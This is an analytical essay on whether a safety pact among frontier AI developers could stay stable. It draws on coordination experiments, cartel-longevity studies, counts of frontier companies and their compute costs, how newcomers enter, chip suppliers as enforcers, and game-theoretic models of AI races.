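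Identical players have no reason to free-ride on a weakest-link good, but they need to trust one another to be careful. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested whether players have that trust. Each player chose an effort level from one to seven, and earned more when the lowest choice in the group was higher but paid for their own effort. Everyone earned the most if all chose seven. In groups of 14 to 16 people, choices fell towards the lowest level within ten rounds, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached the highest. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite this experiment as evidence that smaller groups coordinate more easily.

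If each player is independently careful with a probability of 90%, a player in a pair can expect the other to be careful 90% of the time. In a group of five, the chance that all the others are careful is 66%, and in a group of fifteen it is only 23%. Being careful wastes money if any other player is not, so even small doubts about the others can make people in large groups give up.

Weber (2006) used the same kind of game to study group growth. Groups that started with twelve people ended up at the lowest level, whereas groups that started as pairs and slowly grew to twelve often stayed above it. Slow growth worked only when newcomers had seen how the existing members behaved.

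A pact among two or three AI developers might therefore survive new entrants if they arrive one at a time and can see its record of restraint. But Weber's newcomers wanted the same outcome as everyone else. A new AI company may enter because the established ones are holding back, and their record of restraint won't change its incentives.

### A race between two players

Unlike these experiments, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) includes a race. Its 338 online participants each played a company competing with one rival to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

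The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

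The payoffs make the first result less surprising. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them instead chose Unsafe only once, that player would win the whole prize. Even in the riskiest version, one Unsafe round in nine brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99. Making frequent Unsafe choices very dangerous therefore does little to deter a player who can win by being slightly less careful than a rival.

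The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis, and it is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, they chose Unsafe less often the further ahead they were. This association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

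A rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. With only two players, then, restraint can end quickly once one of them gives it up, but each can also see that its own restraint affects the other's. The experiment doesn't test whether people free-ride on a shared good, because the setback hurts only the player who took the risk.

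### How long real cartels last

Real cartels form even though their members have much more at stake than laboratory participants and usually cannot rely on courts to enforce their agreements. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) studied more than 500 price-fixing cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013.

Levenstein and Suslow's earlier review of many empirical studies, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), reports that cartels last about five years on average. But many collapse within a year, while a sizable share last more than a decade. If safety pacts followed the same pattern, a pact's first year would reveal a lot about its prospects.

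Levenstein and Suslow conclude that the entry of new firms and the need to adjust the agreement when economic conditions change are bigger challenges for cartels than cheating, which theory would suggest is the main cause of collapse. Cheating does bring down some cartels, but price wars often break out because members are bargaining over new terms, so what looks like cheating may really be a failed renegotiation. These findings are a reason to focus less on the incentives inside a small group and more on whether the group stays small.

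Punishment also looks different in practice than in repeated games. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a study of what ended international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifts were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse, and they conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels."

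This doesn't prove that punishment destroys cartels, because the weakest ones probably have the most cheating to punish. In theory, a perfectly credible threat never has to be carried out, so cartels where the threat works would have no record of retaliation. The result on compensation is probably more useful, and it fits Finus and McGinty's argument that payments between members can hold an unequal coalition together.

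The record of known cartels is a poor guide to whether cartels with fewer members last longer, because small groups may be harder to detect. Two firms may be able to keep prices high without talking, as pairs do in the laboratory, and would then leave nothing for a prosecutor to find. A group of ten needs meetings and written quotas, and each additional member is another possible informant. Known cartels therefore probably underrepresent the smallest and most successful groups. Levenstein and Suslow emphasize factors such as flexible organization and barriers to entry, which having few members doesn't guarantee.

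Outside enforcement also affects how long cartels last. The risk of a cartel ending, from any cause, rose significantly after 1995, when competition authorities expanded their efforts against international cartels. A safety pact would face this pressure if authorities regarded it as collusion, but not if it had government approval.

### From fixing prices to slowing down

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. Those in Kosfeld and colleagues' study earned about €24 for two hours, so they gave up little by voting down an unfair organization. A company that turned down a valuable agreement because a rival wouldn't sign would have to explain this to its investors. It might still refuse, but because the rival could overtake it, not because the agreement was unfair. In the public goods games, an outsider gets richer than the members but never takes anything from them.

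AI companies should find it easier to coordinate than laboratory sellers who can't communicate. In the experiments, groups of four had trouble mainly because they had to reach an understanding without talking. Leaders of AI companies can make public statements and negotiate in detail, though the antitrust claims against the companies could discourage private talks.

A price cartel has to hide from the authorities, which makes it hard to hire inspectors or settle disputes in court. A safety pact can be public and can invite outside auditors, but cheating on it may be easier to hide. A cartel member that cuts its price has to tell its customers, and the news may get back to the other members. A developer that skips safety tests or trains a larger model than it agreed to can keep this within the company for months. Without inspections, cheating may therefore be a bigger problem for a safety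 pact than it has been for cartels.

Price cartels and agreements to slow AI development differ most in what members gain. In Selten's four-firm industry, a cartel raises each firm's profit from 16 to 25 as soon as prices rise, so members have a reason to repair the cartel if it falters. AI companies that slow down give up or postpone revenue in return for a lower risk of disaster, which benefits outsiders too. Their agreement would probably break more easily than a price cartel of the same size.

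An agreement among AI developers to slow down could become more like a cartel if it also saved them money, for instance by letting every developer spend less on the next round of computing hardware. Members would then have a selfish reason to stay, and competition authorities would have stronger grounds to object.

New competitors threaten both price cartels and agreements to slow AI development. A price cartel attracts new firms by keeping prices high. An AI slowdown doesn't have to raise prices, but it slows the improvement of the leading companies' models, so the companies behind them need less progress to catch up.

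## How many frontier developers there are and how others join them

How much newcomers threaten a pact depends on how many companies are already near the frontier and how fast another can join them. In late 2026, there are between two and sixteen frontier developers, depending on the definition.

### The companies at the top

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a common way to compare models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, giving the most weight to the most informative tests. Epoch sets the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. It recalculates all the scores as new results come in, so a model's score can change by a few points long after its release.

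Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on this index in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives both a score of 174 and calls the frontier "a two-horse race".

The lead changes often. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no later lead had lasted much longer than three months. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of record holder since 2023. A company in second place can expect to be first before long, so the leading companies are more alike than a ranking on any single day suggests. Models that assume identical players may therefore fit this industry better than they first appear to.

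Other rankings disagree about who is at the top. The testing company Artificial Analysis has its own index, on which only Anthropic and OpenAI had models scoring above 50 in early June 2026. By 17 July there were six such companies, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026):

- Anthropic (60)
- OpenAI (59)
- Moonshot AI, a Chinese company (57)
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (54)
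- Z.ai, another Chinese company (51)
- Meta (51)

A list of pact members drawn from the July index would have left out Google, which Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked seventh in September. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes industry insiders asking whether Google could still catch up. But by late November, its new Gemini 4 models held the first three places on Arena, where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's Chinese report on that ranking, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), puts Meta fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 only seventh. Arena measures what users like, which is a poor guide to danger.

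### The companies close behind

A pact between two leaders would leave the companies just behind them free to overtake. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap corresponds to roughly six months of progress.

In Epoch AI's data for mid-June 2026, the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic both scored about 161. Google (155.1) and Meta (154.6) were less than 7 points behind. Another five developers were less than 14 points behind: xAI (148.9) and the Chinese developers Alibaba (153.2), Z.ai (152.7), Moonshot (151.4) and DeepSeek (149.7). Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model is about ten points wide, so Meta in particular could belong to either group.

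This group can also shrink. Between June and November the top score rose by 13 points, almost as much as in a year at the earlier rate. A company that was six months behind in June and released nothing better by November was then almost a year behind.

The table compares these counts with two others, one based on computing power and one on signatures.

| Way of counting | Date | Number | Developers |
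| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top of Epoch's index | November 2026 | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Within about six months of the top | June 2026 | at least 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index | July 2026 | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai, Meta |
| Enough chips for a very large training run | December 2025 | at least 8 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle |
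| Within about a year of the top | June 2026 | at least 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek |
| First signatories of the Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 | includes IBM and Samsung |

The Seoul commitments are safety pledges that companies made at a summit in South Korea. The signatories are a poor match for the group of frontier developers. Some, such as Samsung and IBM, have no model near the top of these indexes. Five of the six companies scoring above 50 in July 2026 had signed in Seoul, but Moonshot, whose model ranked third, had not.

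Counting frontier developers by chips gives yet another result, because Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own enormous numbers of chips but rent many to other companies. These owners could train a very large model if they kept enough chips for themselves.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Training and running a leading model takes specialized chips. Analysts usually count them in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many the five largest Western developers were using at the end of 2025.

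| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 100,000 chips at the end of 2023, and its computing power grew about 17-fold over the next two years. Developers with more chips do not always have better models. Google probably had more than twice as many chips as SpaceXAI, but SpaceXAI had the better model for much of the summer of 2026, at least on Artificial Analysis' index.

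The chips also need electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives figures that put the power draw of an H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, at about 1.45 kilowatts. A million H100s would need about 1.45 gigawatts, while Nvidia's newer GB200 chips could do the same work with about 0.83 gigawatts. OpenAI reported using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

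Frontier developers also need data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of the construction by renting. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026. Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 of Amazon's own chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s.

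Renting is expensive too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per hour for each H100 equivalent in 2024. At that price, renting a million of them would cost about $17 billion a year. OpenAI's cloud bill was $16.3 billion in 2025, and it has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

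The final training run accounts for only part of this. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, one of the largest totals in Epoch's data. If an H100 achieves a fifth of its maximum speed in training, the run would take about 350 million chip-hours, or 160,000 chips for three months, and cost about $680 million at $1.95 per chip-hour. Globaia reports that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs have probably become more expensive since Grok 4, although newer chips do more work per dollar.

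Companies spend much of the rest on experiments. Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. A newcomer would save a lot by copying only the final run, but it would need to know which run to copy.

The cost of staff is harder to estimate. Few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them already work for a leading developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million.

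AI may ease the staffing obstacle more for some companies than for others. According to Anthropic's own measurements, which Globaia charts, its model Claude led 26% of the work of building new models in August 2026, with a person approving the results. Newcomers can get some of the same help by paying for access to released models, but the leaders can use stronger models that they haven't released. If this help speeds up the leaders' research enough, their lead will grow and fewer companies will be able to keep up.

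### A fixed level of capability gets cheaper

All these costs are for reaching a frontier that keeps advancing. Matching the level another developer reached last year costs much less, and that cost is falling.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This estimate doesn't cover the cost of training, which is better judged by comparing models with similar scores and different release dates. The scores and compute estimates in the next table are Epoch AI's, and the costs come from the same rough calculation as for Grok 4.

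| Model | Release | Score | Training operations | Rough cost of the final run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.1 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $680 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $90 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.4 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 149.7 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |

DeepSeek matched GPT-5 about eight months later with roughly a seventh of the computing power. The exact ratio is doubtful, since Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The comparison may also overstate how good the two Chinese models are. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Epoch notes some evidence that developers tune such models to benchmarks more aggressively. The Chinese developers could also learn from published research and from the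 leaders' models, which spared them some experiments. But even if the true reduction were half as large, the computing power needed would have fallen a lot in less than a year.

The number of companies that have reached a fixed level therefore rises quickly. OpenAI reached 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025. Google had passed 150 by November and Anthropic by February 2026. Z.ai, Meta and Moonshot followed within two weeks of one another in April, and Alibaba in May. The count rose from one to seven in a little over nine months. DeepSeek matched GPT-5 within the margin of error, and SpaceXAI has very probably passed that level since.

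Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second out of 148 models when it came out in November 2025 and 61st out of 240 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The sixty models above it came from far fewer than sixty companies, since each company has released several, but nothing in the ranking suggests that a former runner-up's level stays exclusive for long.

Whether a pact needs to include two companies or ten depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. If the main danger is that developers lose control of a system more capable than any before it, the few companies that might build it first matter most. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, every company whose models have passed that level matters. The leaders get there first, but within a year or so they may be a minority of the companies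 that have reached it.

One objection is that the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous can rise, because defenders use AI too. A model that could break into most companies' systems in 2025 may fail in 2026 because the same holes have been closed. The danger would then depend on how far attackers' models are behind the best available ones, and the leading developers would remain the most important group. This seems more plausible for hacking than for biological weapons, because people can update software in days, while vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to make and distribute. A pact that slowed the leaders could also help by giving people time to prepare for a danger that everyone else will be able to create later, but it would only postpone the problem.

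### Entry by capital

xAI and Meta are the best-funded developers to have joined the frontier so far. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, when OpenAI already had GPT-4. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. It also built Colossus that year, a data centre in Memphis that, according to the company, started with 100,000 H100s and took 122 days to set up.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, two years after the announcement, and scored 147.1 on Epoch's index, the same as o3, OpenAI's flagship model from that April. xAI had reached the frontier by spending heavily on computing power. If Epoch's estimates are anywhere near right, it used several times as much as OpenAI did for GPT-5 and got a slightly weaker model.

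xAI then fell behind again. In April 2026 its Grok 4.3 scored 148.9, about ten points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a week later. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February. xAI rejoined the leaders in July with Grok 4.5. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's best model on Artificial Analysis' index and just below Anthropic's.

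Meta had been training models for years, but by 2025 they were no longer competitive with the best. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and put him in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored about three points below the leader on Epoch's index, which put it less than three months behind. By September, Meta was third on Artificial Analysis's index.

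xAI took about two years to reach the frontier from nothing, and Meta took about ten months to return to it. Meta already had staff, data centres and a large advertising business to pay for them. Few companies could repeat that, though Microsoft and Amazon probably could.

Start-ups with less money have not got nearly as far. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in February 2025, raised $2 billion that July. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt existing open-weight models. In November 2026 the company released a model of its own, Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on Artificial Analysis' index. The model is among the best for its size, but it isn't a frontier model, since the best models had scored 53 on the September version of the index.

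Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. Its main product then was Asimov, a tool that answers questions about a company's code. A year later, Artificial Analysis still ranked an Nvidia model, with a score of 26, as the best American open-weight model, so Reflection had published nothing close to the frontier by then.

Anthropic spends two billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in about 18 days. A start-up with that much money can train a model that would have led the field a year or two ago, but it cannot pay for several years of experiments at the leading developers' pace.

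None of the indexes can rank Safe Superintelligence, because it releases no models. They can't rank a secret government project for the same reason. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024, and it had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It announced at the start that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. With a few billion dollars, it probably can't train a model as large as the leaders' best, but a new and much more efficient method could make the counts above wrong without warning.

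### How a pact changes the reward for entering

The models in the earlier sections assume a fixed number of players. A pact that attracts new players can be stable when its members sign and fail later. In the standard model, a pact of three achieves 100% of the possible gain, but this falls to 45% if two more players arrive and stay outside.

A pact that slows the leaders makes entry more attractive, partly because it lets other companies catch up. If a company is 7 points behind on Epoch's index and improves by 14 points a year, the same pace as the leaders, it will never catch up. If the leaders slow to 7 points a year, it will draw level in 12 months, and if they stop, it will need only six. The prospect of taking the lead by a foreseeable date might well attract investors who would not fund a permanent runner-up.

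Second, a pact makes it cheaper for newcomers to catch up if they wait. Without one, the falling cost of training doesn't help a newcomer much, because the leaders use the same savings to move further ahead. If the leaders stop advancing, the cost of reaching them falls every month. The comparison between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that it could fall several-fold within a year.

Catching up could greatly increase a developer's revenue. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what those two earn from AI, though it also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. The difference in revenue has other causes, such as lower prices and customers' distrust of Chinese suppliers, but it suggests that a company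 loses a lot of business by being a few months behind. A pact that eliminated the lag would let the company compete for that business.

However, the reward for reaching the frontier would shrink as more companies arrived. When four developers released new models within eight days in July 2026, the price of performance just below the top fell by a factor of two to three, according to Artificial Analysis. A company that expects five others to reach a frozen frontier at the same time may decide that getting there isn't worth the money.

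How long the pact lasts matters more than its effect on prices. Given how long xAI and Meta took, a slowdown of three to six months would probably end before a new company could take advantage of it, so only developers already close to the frontier would gain. A slowdown of several years would give even companies that don't yet exist time to benefit.

The effect also depends on what members give up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that starts by devoting 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If the lab expands safety research by cutting capability research, the frontier advances more slowly. If it cuts the customers' share instead, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so outsiders can't get closer.

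In Gan's main scenario, full speed has a 75% chance of leading to catastrophe. Taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, reduces this to 51%. Customers then lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months of rapid progress. The best rule Gan tested, which also slows capability research, lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point with the same budget. The probabilities are assumptions, so the comparison between the rules is more informative than the figures.

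This suggests that a pact could improve safety considerably without giving anyone a chance to overtake. But customers who get slower or more limited service may go elsewhere, and their money would help outsiders grow. Gan's model leaves this out because it has a single lab and represents rivals only by requiring that no capability arrive more than 12 months late. A real rival's speed would depend on how much the lab slowed down and how many customers it turned away.

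### Whether suppliers could keep newcomers out

A newcomer needs chips, and few companies can supply them. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. If these companies and the main chip makers refused to serve anyone who would not accept the pact's limits, they could help enforce a small agreement among developers from outside, as trade restrictions did for the Montreal Protocol. They could also check, at least roughly, what their customers are doing. Gan cites research finding that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or only running one.

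This is probably the best argument that the number of frontier developers will stay small during a pact, and it applies best to start-ups, which have to rent chips. It would have applied less well to xAI. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the chips it used, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. A cloud company could not have stopped xAI, although Nvidia could have refused to sell it the chips.

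The leading developers also use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a world total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. The five developers in Epoch's estimates used about 6 million of these, which fits the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 160,000 for three months, less than 2% of the remaining 9 million. Most of those are already in use for other work, but a newcomer would only have to outbid a small share of the users.

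The supply of chips is also growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2025. Suppliers that wanted to keep newcomers out would have to track where more and more chips went.

Suppliers also have to want to refuse newcomers. Each earns money from every customer it accepts, while all would share the benefits of a pact that holds, so they face a free-rider problem of their own. It is close to the weakest-link kind, because a newcomer needs only one willing supplier. A slowdown might increase the temptation to sell to them. If the leaders trained fewer models and cancelled some orders, suppliers would have unsold capacity, which newcomers could rent more cheaply. This seems unlikely for now. Anthropic states, in a filing that Gan quotes, that demand for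 its computing power has historically exceeded its supply, so it could use the chips it saved on training to serve customers.

Several suppliers compete with the companies they supply. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents part of its capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Apart from any concern for safety, these chip owners could gain commercially from keeping another competitor out, and a competition authority would probably notice. But under these contracts, they also earn more when their rivals grow and rent more chips. If Anthropic and Google agreed to train less and so rented fewer chips, SpaceX would lose revenue and have more chips left for training Grok.

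## Models of two, three and more racing labs

An AI developer that slows down may well lose customers to developers that don't, whereas a country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts but doesn't lose its citizens to the countries that keep polluting. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the industry as a race among companies that want to slow down, or claim to, but can't because the others would overtake them. Part of what a company gains by being faster is what its rivals lose, which economists call business stealing.

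Business stealing gives each member of a pact a reason to defect besides free-riding. In the earlier restrain-or-not example, each player that restrained lost 5 and gave each of the five players 2. Suppose each player that races also takes 1 from each player that restrains. A member that secretly breaks a pact of all five then gets 12 instead of 8, while keeping the pact still brings 5.

But the others also react differently when a member leaves openly. Three members used to be enough for a worthwhile pact. Now three members would each gain 6 from their joint restraint, give up 5 by holding back and lose 2 to the two outsiders, so they would rather race. The pact therefore needs four members. If each racing player takes 4 instead of 1, the pact needs all five players, and one that leaves openly ends up with nothing because the other four start racing too.

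The small-coalition paradox depends on the remaining members continuing to restrain themselves after one leaves. Business stealing makes them less willing to do so, which can make a pact among all developers more stable against open departures, but it also makes secret cheating more tempting. The pact's stability therefore depends heavily on how quickly developers notice what their rivals are doing. Four models of AI races cover different parts of this problem.

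### More teams, less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which each team chooses its level of safety only once. The model appeared in a journal in 2016, and later work on AI races often starts from it.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it is as good as the team's own.

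Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, however many teams there are. The lower safety hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n when there are n teams. With more teams, lowering safety therefore does each team less expected harm but brings the same advantage. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level equal to the smaller of µ/(en) and 1. The next table shows the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 1.

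| Teams | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Only the product of e and n matters here, so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. Two teams that consider losing half as bad as a disaster face no risk of one, but adding a third such team raises the risk to 33%.

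Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the weaker teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When capability matters much more than caution (µ = 10, e = 1), the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This result seems less relevant to frontier developers, because they can test each other's released models.

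Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams that know nobody's capability are always safer than teams that know everyone's. A leader that knows the second team is close behind reduces its safety precautions just enough to stay ahead. This result depends on the teams choosing only once, so it is not a general argument against transparency. In the model, teams can't respond to a rival that becomes more careful or threaten one that becomes less careful.

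### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival.

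In this model, if more firms divide the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction of its share on speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A merger could therefore make the industry safer even if the merged company kept every chip.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which each firm expects to lose from AGI rather than gain, but races anyway. As a made-up example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 40 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 50% whoever wins. With two firms, each expects 25 from the prize and a loss of 20 from the possible catastrophe, for a net gain of 5. With five firms, each expects 10 from the prize and the same loss of 20, for a net loss of 10, so all five would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that drops out alone expects to lose 20, because the other four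 may still cause a catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms in this position may support regulation out of self-interest, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A chief executive who warns about AI while spending billions to build it may therefore be sincere.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra computing power can make AGI safer because firms use part of it for safety. Restricting chips could therefore backfire in an industry that already has few firms.

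If a firm credibly commits to going slower, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its competitors to slow down too, because they have less to fear. In climate models with convex damages, by contrast, outsiders respond to a pact by cutting their own emissions less. Business stealing can therefore make one firm's restraint a reason for others to hold back, though the response may be weak.

### Two firms that watch each other

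*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than AI can advance at full speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. Once either firm exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing here means advancing only as fast as safety research.

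The more advanced firm alone determines the risk, so safety is a weakest-link good. The firms want to avoid disaster, but they also want profits, which grow with a firm's own capability and shrink with its rival's.

The outcome depends on three numbers. A racing firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the risk of racing in a single rate, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

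- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep up permanent pacing.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but always racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3. If one unit of time is ten years, a firm's own racing raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's racing lowers them by 10%. Profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% when both pace. If the hazard is less than 5% a year, the extra growth is worth the risk for both firms. Above 10%, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the lead lets it avoid the danger for a time.

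Between 5% and 10%, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, a firm slightly ahead would get 0.3396 by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. It would slow down if it expected the rival to do the same after catching up. Firms in this range have a coordination problem, which a credible agreement about what each will do next could solve without penalties.

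The middle range has width (1 − g)β, due entirely to business stealing. A larger β also lowers the bottom cutoff, because the firms gain less from racing together when each mostly takes profits from the other. As in the five-player example, rivalry makes mutual restraint more valuable, provided nobody can race unnoticed.

Pacing also requires the leader to give up its advantage. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually has to wait for it. The leader agrees to wait only if safety research isn't too far behind. A company well ahead in both capability and revenue would probably find waiting the hardest part of any pact.

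Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can see its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead during the lag and keep it even after the other responds. In the middle range, the firms can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the formula gives these limits:

| Hazard from going beyond the safe level | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
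| --- | --- |
| 5% a year | none |
| 6% a year | about 10 months |
| 7.5% a year | about 2 years and 8 months |
| 9% a year | about 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | any |

The exact lags mean little because the growth and discount rates are invented, but the pattern shows how quickly the need for transparency falls as the perceived danger rises. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let an outside evaluator such as METR, a research group that tests AI models, follow their internal progress.

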